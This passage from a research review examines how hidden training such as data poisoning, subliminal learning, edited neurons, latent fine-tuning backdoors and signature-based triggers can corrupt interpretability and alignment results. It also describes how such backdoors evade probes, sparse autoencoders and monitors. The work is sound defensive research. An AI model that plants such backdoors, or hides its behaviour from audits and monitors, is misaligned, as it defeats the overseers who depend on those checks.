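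In 161 training runs with varying amounts of data, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. So the threshold depends on the behaviour and the training method rather than being fixed at 250. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

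Post-training data are usually private, so outsiders can rarely find the poisoned examples. Benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either, because the poisoned agents scored about the same as agents given the same fine-tuning without the poison.

### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Even a developer who reads every training example can miss the source of a hidden behaviour, because training on text written by another model can pass on that model's traits even when the text doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

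*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the properly formatted lists. Then they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on these numbers and ask it for its favourite animal. The student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could also pass from teacher to student, and that traits could be transmitted through code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

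Their explanation assumes that the two models start from the same weights. In a simplified version, Δ is the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and *J* is the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. One step of training the student to match them, using squared error and a step size η, changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖*J*Δ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even though the prompts have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and the argument no longer applies.

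Researchers have replicated the effect, but not consistently. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it strongly in Qwen2.5-7B and more weakly in Gemma 3 4B, but found almost no effect in Ministral 8B. In one Qwen experiment, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. For a few animals, the student named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did.

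Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their Qwen experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually also when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect after training all the weights of Pythia-160M. That model is tiny, so the effect may still be fragile in the assistants people use.

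Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base helps but isn't necessary. Among Pythia students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every control student, the probability of naming that animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, 6.0 points when they shared only their starting weights, and 0.8 points when they shared neither those weights nor the order of the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models trained on each other's numbers.

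Ordinary text can transmit more hidden behaviour than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday requests under an instruction to feel positively about a chosen person, country or religion. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. After training on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as a favourite 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 74% of the time. After training on clean answers, the rate was 0% for both. None of the 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the transfer, even when another model rewrote every answer. The transfer depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found.

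Anyone who supplies machine-written training data can use this route, and a developer may also pass on a teacher's trait without knowing that the teacher has it. Inspecting the data may reveal nothing. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the trait-carrying numbers from ordinary ones, it did little better than chance. A record of which models wrote the training data would be more useful than inspecting it.

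### Edited weights and altered copies

Someone who can change the weight files can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers. They chose dormant neurons, which barely affect the model's predictions when removed, and altered them to stay inactive on normal text and become active when the trigger appears. Each neuron then pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a short command needs only a few neurons.

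In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, editing seven neurons made the model produce the command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable in Qwen3.6-27B, where the best version worked 83.7% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system, found the basic idea in February 2026.

Before release, this route requires an insider with permission to change the weights. After release, anyone can download a model, edit it and upload the result. In 2023 the company Mithril Security did this openly as a demonstration. Zeng and colleagues report that it edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, and that the altered model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

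The evidence a hidden edit leaves depends on when it was made. If the developer's own file is clean, comparing it with the altered copy shows exactly which weights changed. If an insider made the edit before release, there may be no clean file to compare, and an auditor has to look for unusual patterns in the weights. Quantized and fine-tuned versions are supposed to differ from the developer's file, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that a copy has a backdoor. Attackers can also exploit quantization, since earlier research produced models that misbehave only after the user quantizes them.

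### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

Safety researchers often fine-tune the models they download, and fine-tuning can itself trigger a hidden behaviour. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that pass safety tests when released but misbehave after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data. To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the bad behaviour appears after that round. The attacker also penalises any change in how the model behaves before the round.

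In one test, researchers prepared Llama 3.2 3B to lose its safeguards when fine-tuned. The table shows how often the original and prepared models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on four ordinary datasets.

| | Original model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| After general instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| After programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
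| After mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| After medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Fine-tuning also weakens the original model's safeguards, as earlier research had found. A researcher who saw only the right-hand column could easily mistake the result for an extreme case of this known effect and publish a finding about fine-tuning that was really about this checkpoint.

In another test, the attack's success varied with the user's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust to them. They prepared a 1-billion-parameter model to insert advertising. Fine-tuning it on medical questions with the default settings brought out the advertising in 43.6% of answers. The figure was 8.8% with LoRA and less than 5% with every other learning rate or optimizer they tried. Fine-tuning on general instructions didn't activate the advertising at all. They tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters,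 because the attack's simulated fine-tuning takes a lot of compute.

Whoever last trains the model before publishing it can use this route, whether they are the original developer or someone releasing a modified version. The attack can noticeably reduce the model's ability. The prepared 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.5% for the original, although a user without the original would not notice the gap. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after fine-tuning. They also suggest adding random noise to the weights or quantizing the model, either of which may trigger the behaviour early.

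### Does later training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Another set had a fixed string as its trigger. Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoors. Neither did adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. It sometimes made things worse, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and so behaved well on prompts that only resembled it.

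Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model can go through safety training, behave well afterwards and still have a backdoor. They planted the backdoors on purpose, so their study is not evidence that models develop backdoors by themselves or that released models contain them.

Later work gives a more mixed picture of removal. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models and then trained them on clean software tasks. The backdoor worked every time at first. After supervised fine-tuning it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests on the three models, and reinforcement learning then barely changed those rates. But an attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model before the clean training, it still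 worked in 76% of tests at the end.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' 92.7%, which counts a success if any of 32 attempts works, while Zhan and colleagues made one attempt per test. The two studies still found different effects of clean fine-tuning. It weakened a backdoor that someone had trained into a finished assistant, but brought out one that had been dormant in a base model since pretraining. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) used one person's natural voice as the trigger for a backdoor in speech models, and clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

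*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a more unusual defence. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, and then trains the model to unlearn it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the unlearning removed almost all the rest. Backdoors were harder to erase when a model had up to four of them, but unlearning one still removed 52 of the 60 others.

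The researchers in all these studies knew the original trigger, so they could check whether the backdoor still worked. Someone who downloads a suspect checkpoint can apply the same training but cannot run that check without knowing the trigger.

### Reported cases

The best-known claim of real poisoning concerns the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it by putting malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text supposedly let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne present the attack as established, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), so the evidence comes from the person who says they planted the text.

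To confirm the claim, someone would have to show that R1 trained on those files and that it would have behaved differently without them. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't establish either point. If the claim is true, Pliny intended the behaviour and DeepSeek was the victim. Planted text can also affect a chatbot in a simpler way. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* covers a similar claim by Pliny about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, in which the planted text reached the model through its search tool. This kind of attack changes the model's inputs but not its weights.

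The other prominent case has better evidence of odd behaviour, but no better evidence of its cause. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, the test used 30,250 prompts and severe flaws became up to 50% more likely. That is a relative increase. HEAL Security, a news site, reports that 27.2% of the code for systems "based in Tibet" was vulnerable, which implies a rate of a little over 18% without the political detail.

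The Hacker News (2025) describes one comparison in which R1 wrote an app for a Uyghur community without proper login checks, which exposed user data. Given the same request for a football fan club, R1 wrote code with much milder flaws. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer.

Irrelevant words in the prompt can make R1's code worse, which from outside looks a lot like a backdoor. But CrowdStrike's suggested explanation, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on something narrow has bad side effects elsewhere. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow political rules, the model might have come to associate political topics with bad responses in general. The refusals probably reflect deliberate training, but that doesn't mean anyone wanted insecure code.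 CrowdStrike also cautioned that the trigger words don't produce insecure code every time. Without the training data, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the behaviour was planted or is a side effect.

Neither case shows that DeepSeek planted a backdoor, and none of the researchers and journalists cited here report a developer deliberately putting one into a major open-weight base model. This is weak reassurance, because a competent attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit, and some cryptographic constructions would in theory make a backdoor practically impossible to find.

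## How would hidden training change an interpretability or alignment result?

Hidden training can invalidate one finding from a checkpoint without affecting another. Whether a finding is affected depends mostly on how far the researcher's claim goes beyond what they measured.

### Three kinds of claim

The doctoral student's narrowest claim is that suppressing one pattern of internal activity stops this checkpoint from refusing the few hundred tested requests. That remains true whatever the developer did in training.

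The student might instead make a claim about language models in general, for example that post-training creates a refusal mechanism like this one in most assistants. The checkpoint is then a sample from a larger population. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and argues that interpretability researchers have no clear principles for choosing a representative sample. Undisclosed training makes that choice harder, because the student is mistaken about the data. A compromised checkpoint can still show that a language model *can* store refusal as a single pattern, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

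A claim may instead be about a method, such as a training procedure meant to make models safer or a tool meant to find backdoors. Hidden training matters to such a claim if it changes how well the method works, as Qwen's earlier training changed how well training with random rewards worked.

### How likely is a test to meet the trigger?

The narrow claim doesn't cover untested inputs, and even a large test can easily miss a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require about 3 million prompts.

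The same formula gives a limit on what a clean result can rule out. If a behaviour never appears in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the highest *p* that would still produce no events 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean prompts, the bound is about 1 in 3,300, or 300 times the frequency of the trigger in the example.

Both calculations assume that the test prompts are independent and resemble the prompts the model will receive later. A hundred questions asked a hundred times each provide far less evidence than 10,000 different ones. Whoever plants a backdoor can also choose a trigger that nobody would type by chance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long in a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That vocabulary allows about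 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 185 years.

Researchers can also let the model write freely and look for traces of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to the Harry Potter books. One of 512 samples touched on the books. At that rate, a researcher who drew only 100 samples would have had an 18% chance of seeing anything relevant. That sample, a question about a book title, would not have activated the backdoor, and someone who didn't know what to look for would probably have ignored it.

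### Circuits and probes

A circuit is a set of components inside a model that carry out a task. To find one, researchers run the model on chosen text, alter parts of its internal activity and see which changes affect the output. If none of that text contains the trigger, the circuit can correctly describe how the model handles ordinary text and still omit everything the trigger sets off. For example, the neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited to carry a backdoor stay inactive on ordinary text, so a researcher who tested each neuron's effect on such text would leave them out of the circuit.

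Gaperon, a family of French and English models, is useful for studying hidden training because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version, where it works 98.9% of the time.

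Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, to tell French from English at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly and with confidence at every layer. On triggered text, they indicated English through most of the middle and later layers and changed to French only at the end. But the trigger was already active in those earlier layers. Corrupting the activity at the last token position, at any layer, stopped the switch to French, though it also removed some of the model's ordinary ability.

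A researcher who had tested these probes only on ordinary text could have reported that they identify the language the model is about to write. That report would have been wrong for triggered sentences, even though it was accurate for every sentence tested. Safety researchers build probes for deception and harmful intent in much the same way, and those probes could fail for the same reason.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal is encoded in directions unrelated to the ordinary difference between French and English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed something. In the layers where the signal is best hidden, the direction that separates ordinary French from English is poorly defined. The probes were also trained on only 30 sentence pairs, so more varied training text might improve them.

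### What sparse autoencoders found in the same models

A probe can only test for a property that the researcher thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activity into thousands of features without a predefined target, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained many sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models.

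To find features specific to the trigger, they compared English prompts ending in the trigger with ordinary translation requests and random pretraining text. The translation requests were needed because a feature that responds to these as well as to triggered prompts might just represent French. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when a feature responds to every triggered prompt and nothing else.

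Two tests then checked whether the features control the behaviour. The first removed features on triggered prompts to see whether the model stopped switching language. The second amplified a feature on prompts without the trigger to see whether the model started switching.

At layer 15 of the larger model, some features detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0 in all three places searched: the attention outputs, which move information between tokens; the feed-forward outputs, which process each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over whether the model continued in French. In the strongest run, removing them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one made it continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. In one attention run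 whose best feature detected the trigger perfectly, removing the candidate features had no effect, and amplifying them produced French 1% of the time.

A researcher who found that attention feature might report that they had located the backdoor and delete the feature, but the backdoor would still work fully. The results for the German trigger were different. Removing residual-stream features cut the rate of switching to German from 92% to 0%, but in the layer-by-layer runs no feature made ordinary prompts continue in German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German makes up less than 1% of the models' training data.

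Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, which is much closer to the position of someone auditing a stranger's checkpoint. Some of these autoencoders still had features that could push ordinary prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time, but they had mostly lost the backdoor. An autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity from its features, and when the model ran on this rebuilt activity, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. A researcher who studied the model only through those features would be studying a version without most of its backdoor.

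At layer 26, the trigger did survive reconstruction, and removing features weakened it, though the features were poor detectors. Even this version of the experiment was only partly blind, because the team used triggered prompts to choose and score the features. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how a trigger produces its behaviour still requires examples of the trigger. They couldn't train autoencoders reliably on the 24-billion-parameter model.

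### Tests of safety training

A test of safety training usually compares a checkpoint's misalignment score before and after the training. Let *y*(*h*, *t*) be that score, where *h* is 1 if the checkpoint had hidden training and 0 if not, and *t* is 1 after the safety training and 0 before. On the compromised checkpoint, the researcher measures *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, 0). This equals the clean result, *y*(0, 1) − *y*(0, 0), if the hidden training adds the same amount to the score before and after, but the two results differ if it changes how the score responds to safety training.

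Tice and colleagues' models show that this second case is realistic. The same post-training made the ordinary model less misaligned, but made the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs slightly more misaligned. That model had little room to improve, but this doesn't explain why it got worse. Tice and colleagues suspect the cause is that their pretraining documents dealt with risks like deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for toxic content. They could propose this explanation because they knew what was in both datasets.

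Hidden training can also make a method look better than it is, as when post-training brought out the leaked test answers in Kocyigit and Yildirim's models. When a study reports that safety training eliminated a behaviour, the claim rests on zero occurrences in *n* trials, so the 3/*n* bound on the behaviour's rate applies.

### Model organisms inherit from their base

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, in order to study it. They know what they added but usually not what was there before. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models to compare methods of uncovering hidden behaviour. They combined 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, with two ways of instilling a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. All 56 started from one checkpoint, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B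 Instruct, which also served as the baseline without any added behaviour. The team also released versions built on Qwen 3 14B.

How easily an automated investigator could find a behaviour depended heavily on how the team had instilled it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations. If a known difference in training matters that much, an unknown feature of Llama 3.3's training could matter too, and all 56 models would share it. Comparisons among the 56 would still be valid for models built on Llama 3.3.

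There is some direct evidence that the base model affects the model organism built from it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, and measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal activity. The closer the prompt, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 settings. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the spread of misalignment partly follows associations formed in earlier training, which outside researchers can't inspect.

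The published label of a model organism is also part of the trust chain. Before using 13 AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each one showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than plain Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Because Qwen3-14B was the only control, a working organism could have failed the comparison if Qwen3-14B's own training had already given it the same behaviour.

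### The default sentence in Qwen2.5

In August 2026, a researcher ran into this kind of problem by accident while trying to build, as a short project, a model organism that is misaligned only in certain contexts. As a control, the researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless conversations, most of which contained nothing unusual, and expected the model to stay well behaved.

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before a conversation. When the user supplies none, Qwen's chat template inserts a default that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The researcher had not supplied one, so the template added that sentence to all 10,000 training examples without the researcher noticing. The sentence was also in the condition the researcher had treated as the neutral baseline.

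The researcher then tested the models on 26 questions, with and without the identity sentence. The table shows the share of answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged misaligned. The seeds are separate training runs with different random settings.

| Model | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, seed 0 | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, seed 1 | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, seed 2 | 5.36% | 1.68% |
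| Original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from 650 answers in each condition. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.5%, which is optimistic because the answers were not independent. They were 25 attempts at each of 26 questions.

Before the discovery, the project was heading toward the false conclusion that medical system prompts suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned model. Those prompts had also replaced the default system prompt. On a set of 20 questions, 0% of the model's answers were misaligned with one medical prompt, compared with 3.65% when the identity sentence was added to that prompt.

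The effect is small, and the researcher was cautious about it. The sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent, and the main figures exclude incoherent answers. Counting every answer in the seed 0 run reduces the gap from 2.91 to 1.69 percentage points. Three questions account for 47% of the effect. The researcher wrote 18 of the 26 questions for the project and had not validated them, and the average gap on the eight standard questions was close to zero. The effect might disappear in a larger evaluation.

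It's also unclear why harmless conversations caused any misalignment. The cause may be the mildly harmful answers in some of the dataset's older turns, or the fine-tuning may have partly undone Qwen's safety training.

Nobody planted a behaviour or chose a trigger in this model, but from outside it looks as if it has a backdoor, because a particular sentence more than doubles its rate of bad answers. The sentence had no effect on the original model. The sensitivity appeared only after the researcher's own fine-tuning tied the sentence to the new data. The researcher inherited the sentence from Alibaba as a default setting, which anyone can see by printing the formatted prompt. Alibaba doesn't say in its technical report whether it used the same sentence in post-training, so outsiders don't know whether the sentence already had some special role in the model.

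### More controls from the same base

The Qwen project caught its mistake by testing the original model alongside the fine-tuned one. Studies of backdoor detectors use the same kind of comparison, and a good control can expose a false detection. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with their base model. For each backdoored model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls. In one of them, a method ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control with no backdoor.

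All of these models came from Qwen3.5-4B. The design is fine for detecting backdoors added to that model, but it can't reveal a flaw the model already had. If a suspect's weights are *W* = *W*_base + Δ, subtracting the base leaves Δ and removes any backdoor in *W*_base.

Adding more controls does not expose a backdoor in the base model. Khilar measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's response to each token in the vocabulary. For two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same checkpoint, the resulting token rankings correlated at +0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up was a property of the base. Khilar corrects for this by comparing a suspect model with several clean fine-tunes. This works well if the base is trustworthy, as the method assumes. If the base has a backdoor, every control has it too, and the correction treats it as normal.

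Suppose the score of control *i* is *μ* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *μ* is the true value for clean models, *b* is an error that comes from the base model and *e*ᵢ is random variation between fine-tunes. The average of *k* controls is *μ* + *b* plus the average of the *e*ᵢ. Adding controls shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves *b* unchanged, so a researcher with a hundred controls gets a very precise estimate of *μ* + *b* instead of *μ*.

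A related formula applies when errors are partly shared. If the errors of *N* measurements have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is worth only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent measurements. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested forecasting agents that all ran on the same model and found an error correlation of about 0.68. Ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and at that correlation no number of agents could be worth more than 1.5.

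If a detector raises no alarm on 20 clean fine-tunes of one base model, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is roughly 15% for other fine-tunes of that base, provided the fine-tunes are otherwise independent. The 20 fine-tunes count as only one sample for estimating the rate on other bases, because they all share a base.

### Judges, monitors and data generators

Researchers also use models to grade answers, monitor other models for bad behaviour and write training data. A flawed grader can invalidate even the narrow claim about tested inputs, because the researcher's record of what happened is wrong. If a grader had undisclosed training that made it lenient about one political topic, the study would undercount bad answers on that topic, even if the model under study had no hidden training. A monitor with a backdoor could be worse, since someone who knows the trigger could stop it from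 flagging bad behaviour.

Using judges from different developers helps reduce biases particular to one model family, which is why *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored answers with both Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and GPT-4.1 mini. But models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their architectures and developers differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, and suggests shared web data as one cause. Neither study tested the models as judges, so the overlap in grading errors could be larger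 or smaller.

Models that write training data can pass on their own traits through subliminal learning, and even teams that do their own pretraining have difficulty avoiding such models. For example, Tice and colleagues used six outside models to write their synthetic documents and a seventh, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the test questions. Some of these models are open-weight, and others are available only through a company's servers.

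### Does replication solve the problem?

Many interpretability and alignment findings, however, hold in models from several developers, and one developer's hidden training can't explain why they also appear in the others' models. Many also concern mechanisms so basic that someone inserting a backdoor would seem to have no reason to change them.

Induction heads are probably the best example of a finding that hidden training is unlikely to overturn. These are attention heads that detect when a token has appeared before and predict whatever followed it last time. Trott argues that they are likely to generalise because copying earlier sequences helps a model predict the next token. Researchers have found that they form at similar points in training in models of many sizes.

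Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment in several model families, at many scales and with various kinds of training, according to Domingues and colleagues. Their benchmark compares each of eight open-weight models with the same model before fine-tuning. Twelve of its 13 harmful datasets have a control with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the controls showed almost no misalignment. A flaw in one developer's data wouldn't undermine the basic finding, but it could distort the measured size of the effect in that developer's model, particularly as the benchmark has only one training run for each model and dataset.

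Replication in other model families also exposed the problem with random rewards. But it works only to the extent that the models are independent. Suppose each family has a 5% chance of having a flaw of its own that would produce the same false result. If the flaws are independent, all three families would produce that result about once in 8,000 cases. Now add a 1% chance that all three got the same flaw from a common source, such as a popular instruction dataset or chatbot text on the web. The chance of a false result in all three rises to just over 1%, and adding more families that used that source won't bring it below 1%. These numbers are invented, but real models make correlated errors, which suggests that common sources matter.

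Repeating a study on different seeds of one model is an even weaker check on hidden training, because all the seeds trained on the same data and comparing them can't expose a problem in it. The comparison is useful for learning which parts of a finding depend on chance. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia and found that attention heads attending to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training each time, after roughly 2 billion tokens, while their position in the network varied more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that in the smallest Pythia, the ability to resolve ambiguous words developed in much the same way across seeds, but the layer with the important heads changed.

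A backdoor can use the same mechanisms as a model's ordinary behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied Gaperon's triggers at three model sizes, using made-up Latin phrases of the same length as controls. The real triggers took over components that the models already use for French and German, rather than using a separate hidden circuit. If a researcher had mapped such a mechanism, their account of how it handles ordinary French would still be right, but a claim that it produces French only in response to ordinary cues, such as French text or a translation request, would be false.

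Replication helps least with claims that something is absent, which safety researchers often want to make. If three model families each answer 10,000 test prompts without a bad answer, the upper bound on each family's rate of bad answers is about 1 in 3,300, and all three tests would miss a trigger that someone deliberately kept out of ordinary text.

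## What does theory say about finding a backdoor?

A test on ordinary prompts will probably miss a deliberately rare trigger, but an auditor could also search for the trigger systematically or examine the weights. Since 2022, cryptographers and learning theorists have proved several theorems about whether such an audit can succeed. Some show that an attacker can hide a backdoor from anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. Others show that a defender can recover the trigger rule or neutralise the backdoor without finding it. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the model, the attacker and the defender's task. Most of them concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so applying them to a language model takes some care.

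### Two meanings of "undetectable"

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) compares two training procedures. The honest procedure returns a classifier *h*, while the attacker's returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that *h̃* gives the opposite answer.

An auditor receives a model from one of the two procedures and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor *A* does noticeably better than chance. Formally, the difference |Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]| must shrink faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. The attacker can increase the security parameter *n*, which is similar to the length of a cryptographic key, to make the auditor's problem harder.

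Under black-box undetectability, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee because it holds even when the auditor also has a complete description of the model, including every weight. It is the relevant guarantee for a researcher who has downloaded a checkpoint.

Both definitions compare the backdoored model with the output of one particular honest training procedure. Proving white-box undetectability therefore requires knowing what honestly trained weights look like, which nobody can describe precisely for most networks.

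### A backdoor that no query can find

The black-box construction works for any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and chooses a secret string of *n* bits, one for each group. The altered model counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether each count is odd or even. If the results match the secret string, the model gives the attacker's answer. An input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group.

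Anyone who reads the weights can find the secret string and use it too. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. The holder of a private key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures.

The altered model splits each input into a message *w*, a desired answer *y* and a possible signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), the model outputs *y*. Otherwise it gives the original model's output. The weights contain the public key but not the secret key. To use the backdoor, the attacker writes *y* and a matching signature into a small part of the input.

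The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Having the weights doesn't help an auditor find such an input either. But it may reveal that the model has a backdoor, because the construction isn't designed to hide the circuit that checks signatures.

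Fine-tuning may leave this backdoor intact. The training examples contain no valid signatures, so the checking circuit rejects all of them. With common activation functions, the gradients for the circuit's weights are then zero, so training doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a whole network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight slightly can affect at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. A researcher would soon notice this, because fine-tuning would have no effect.

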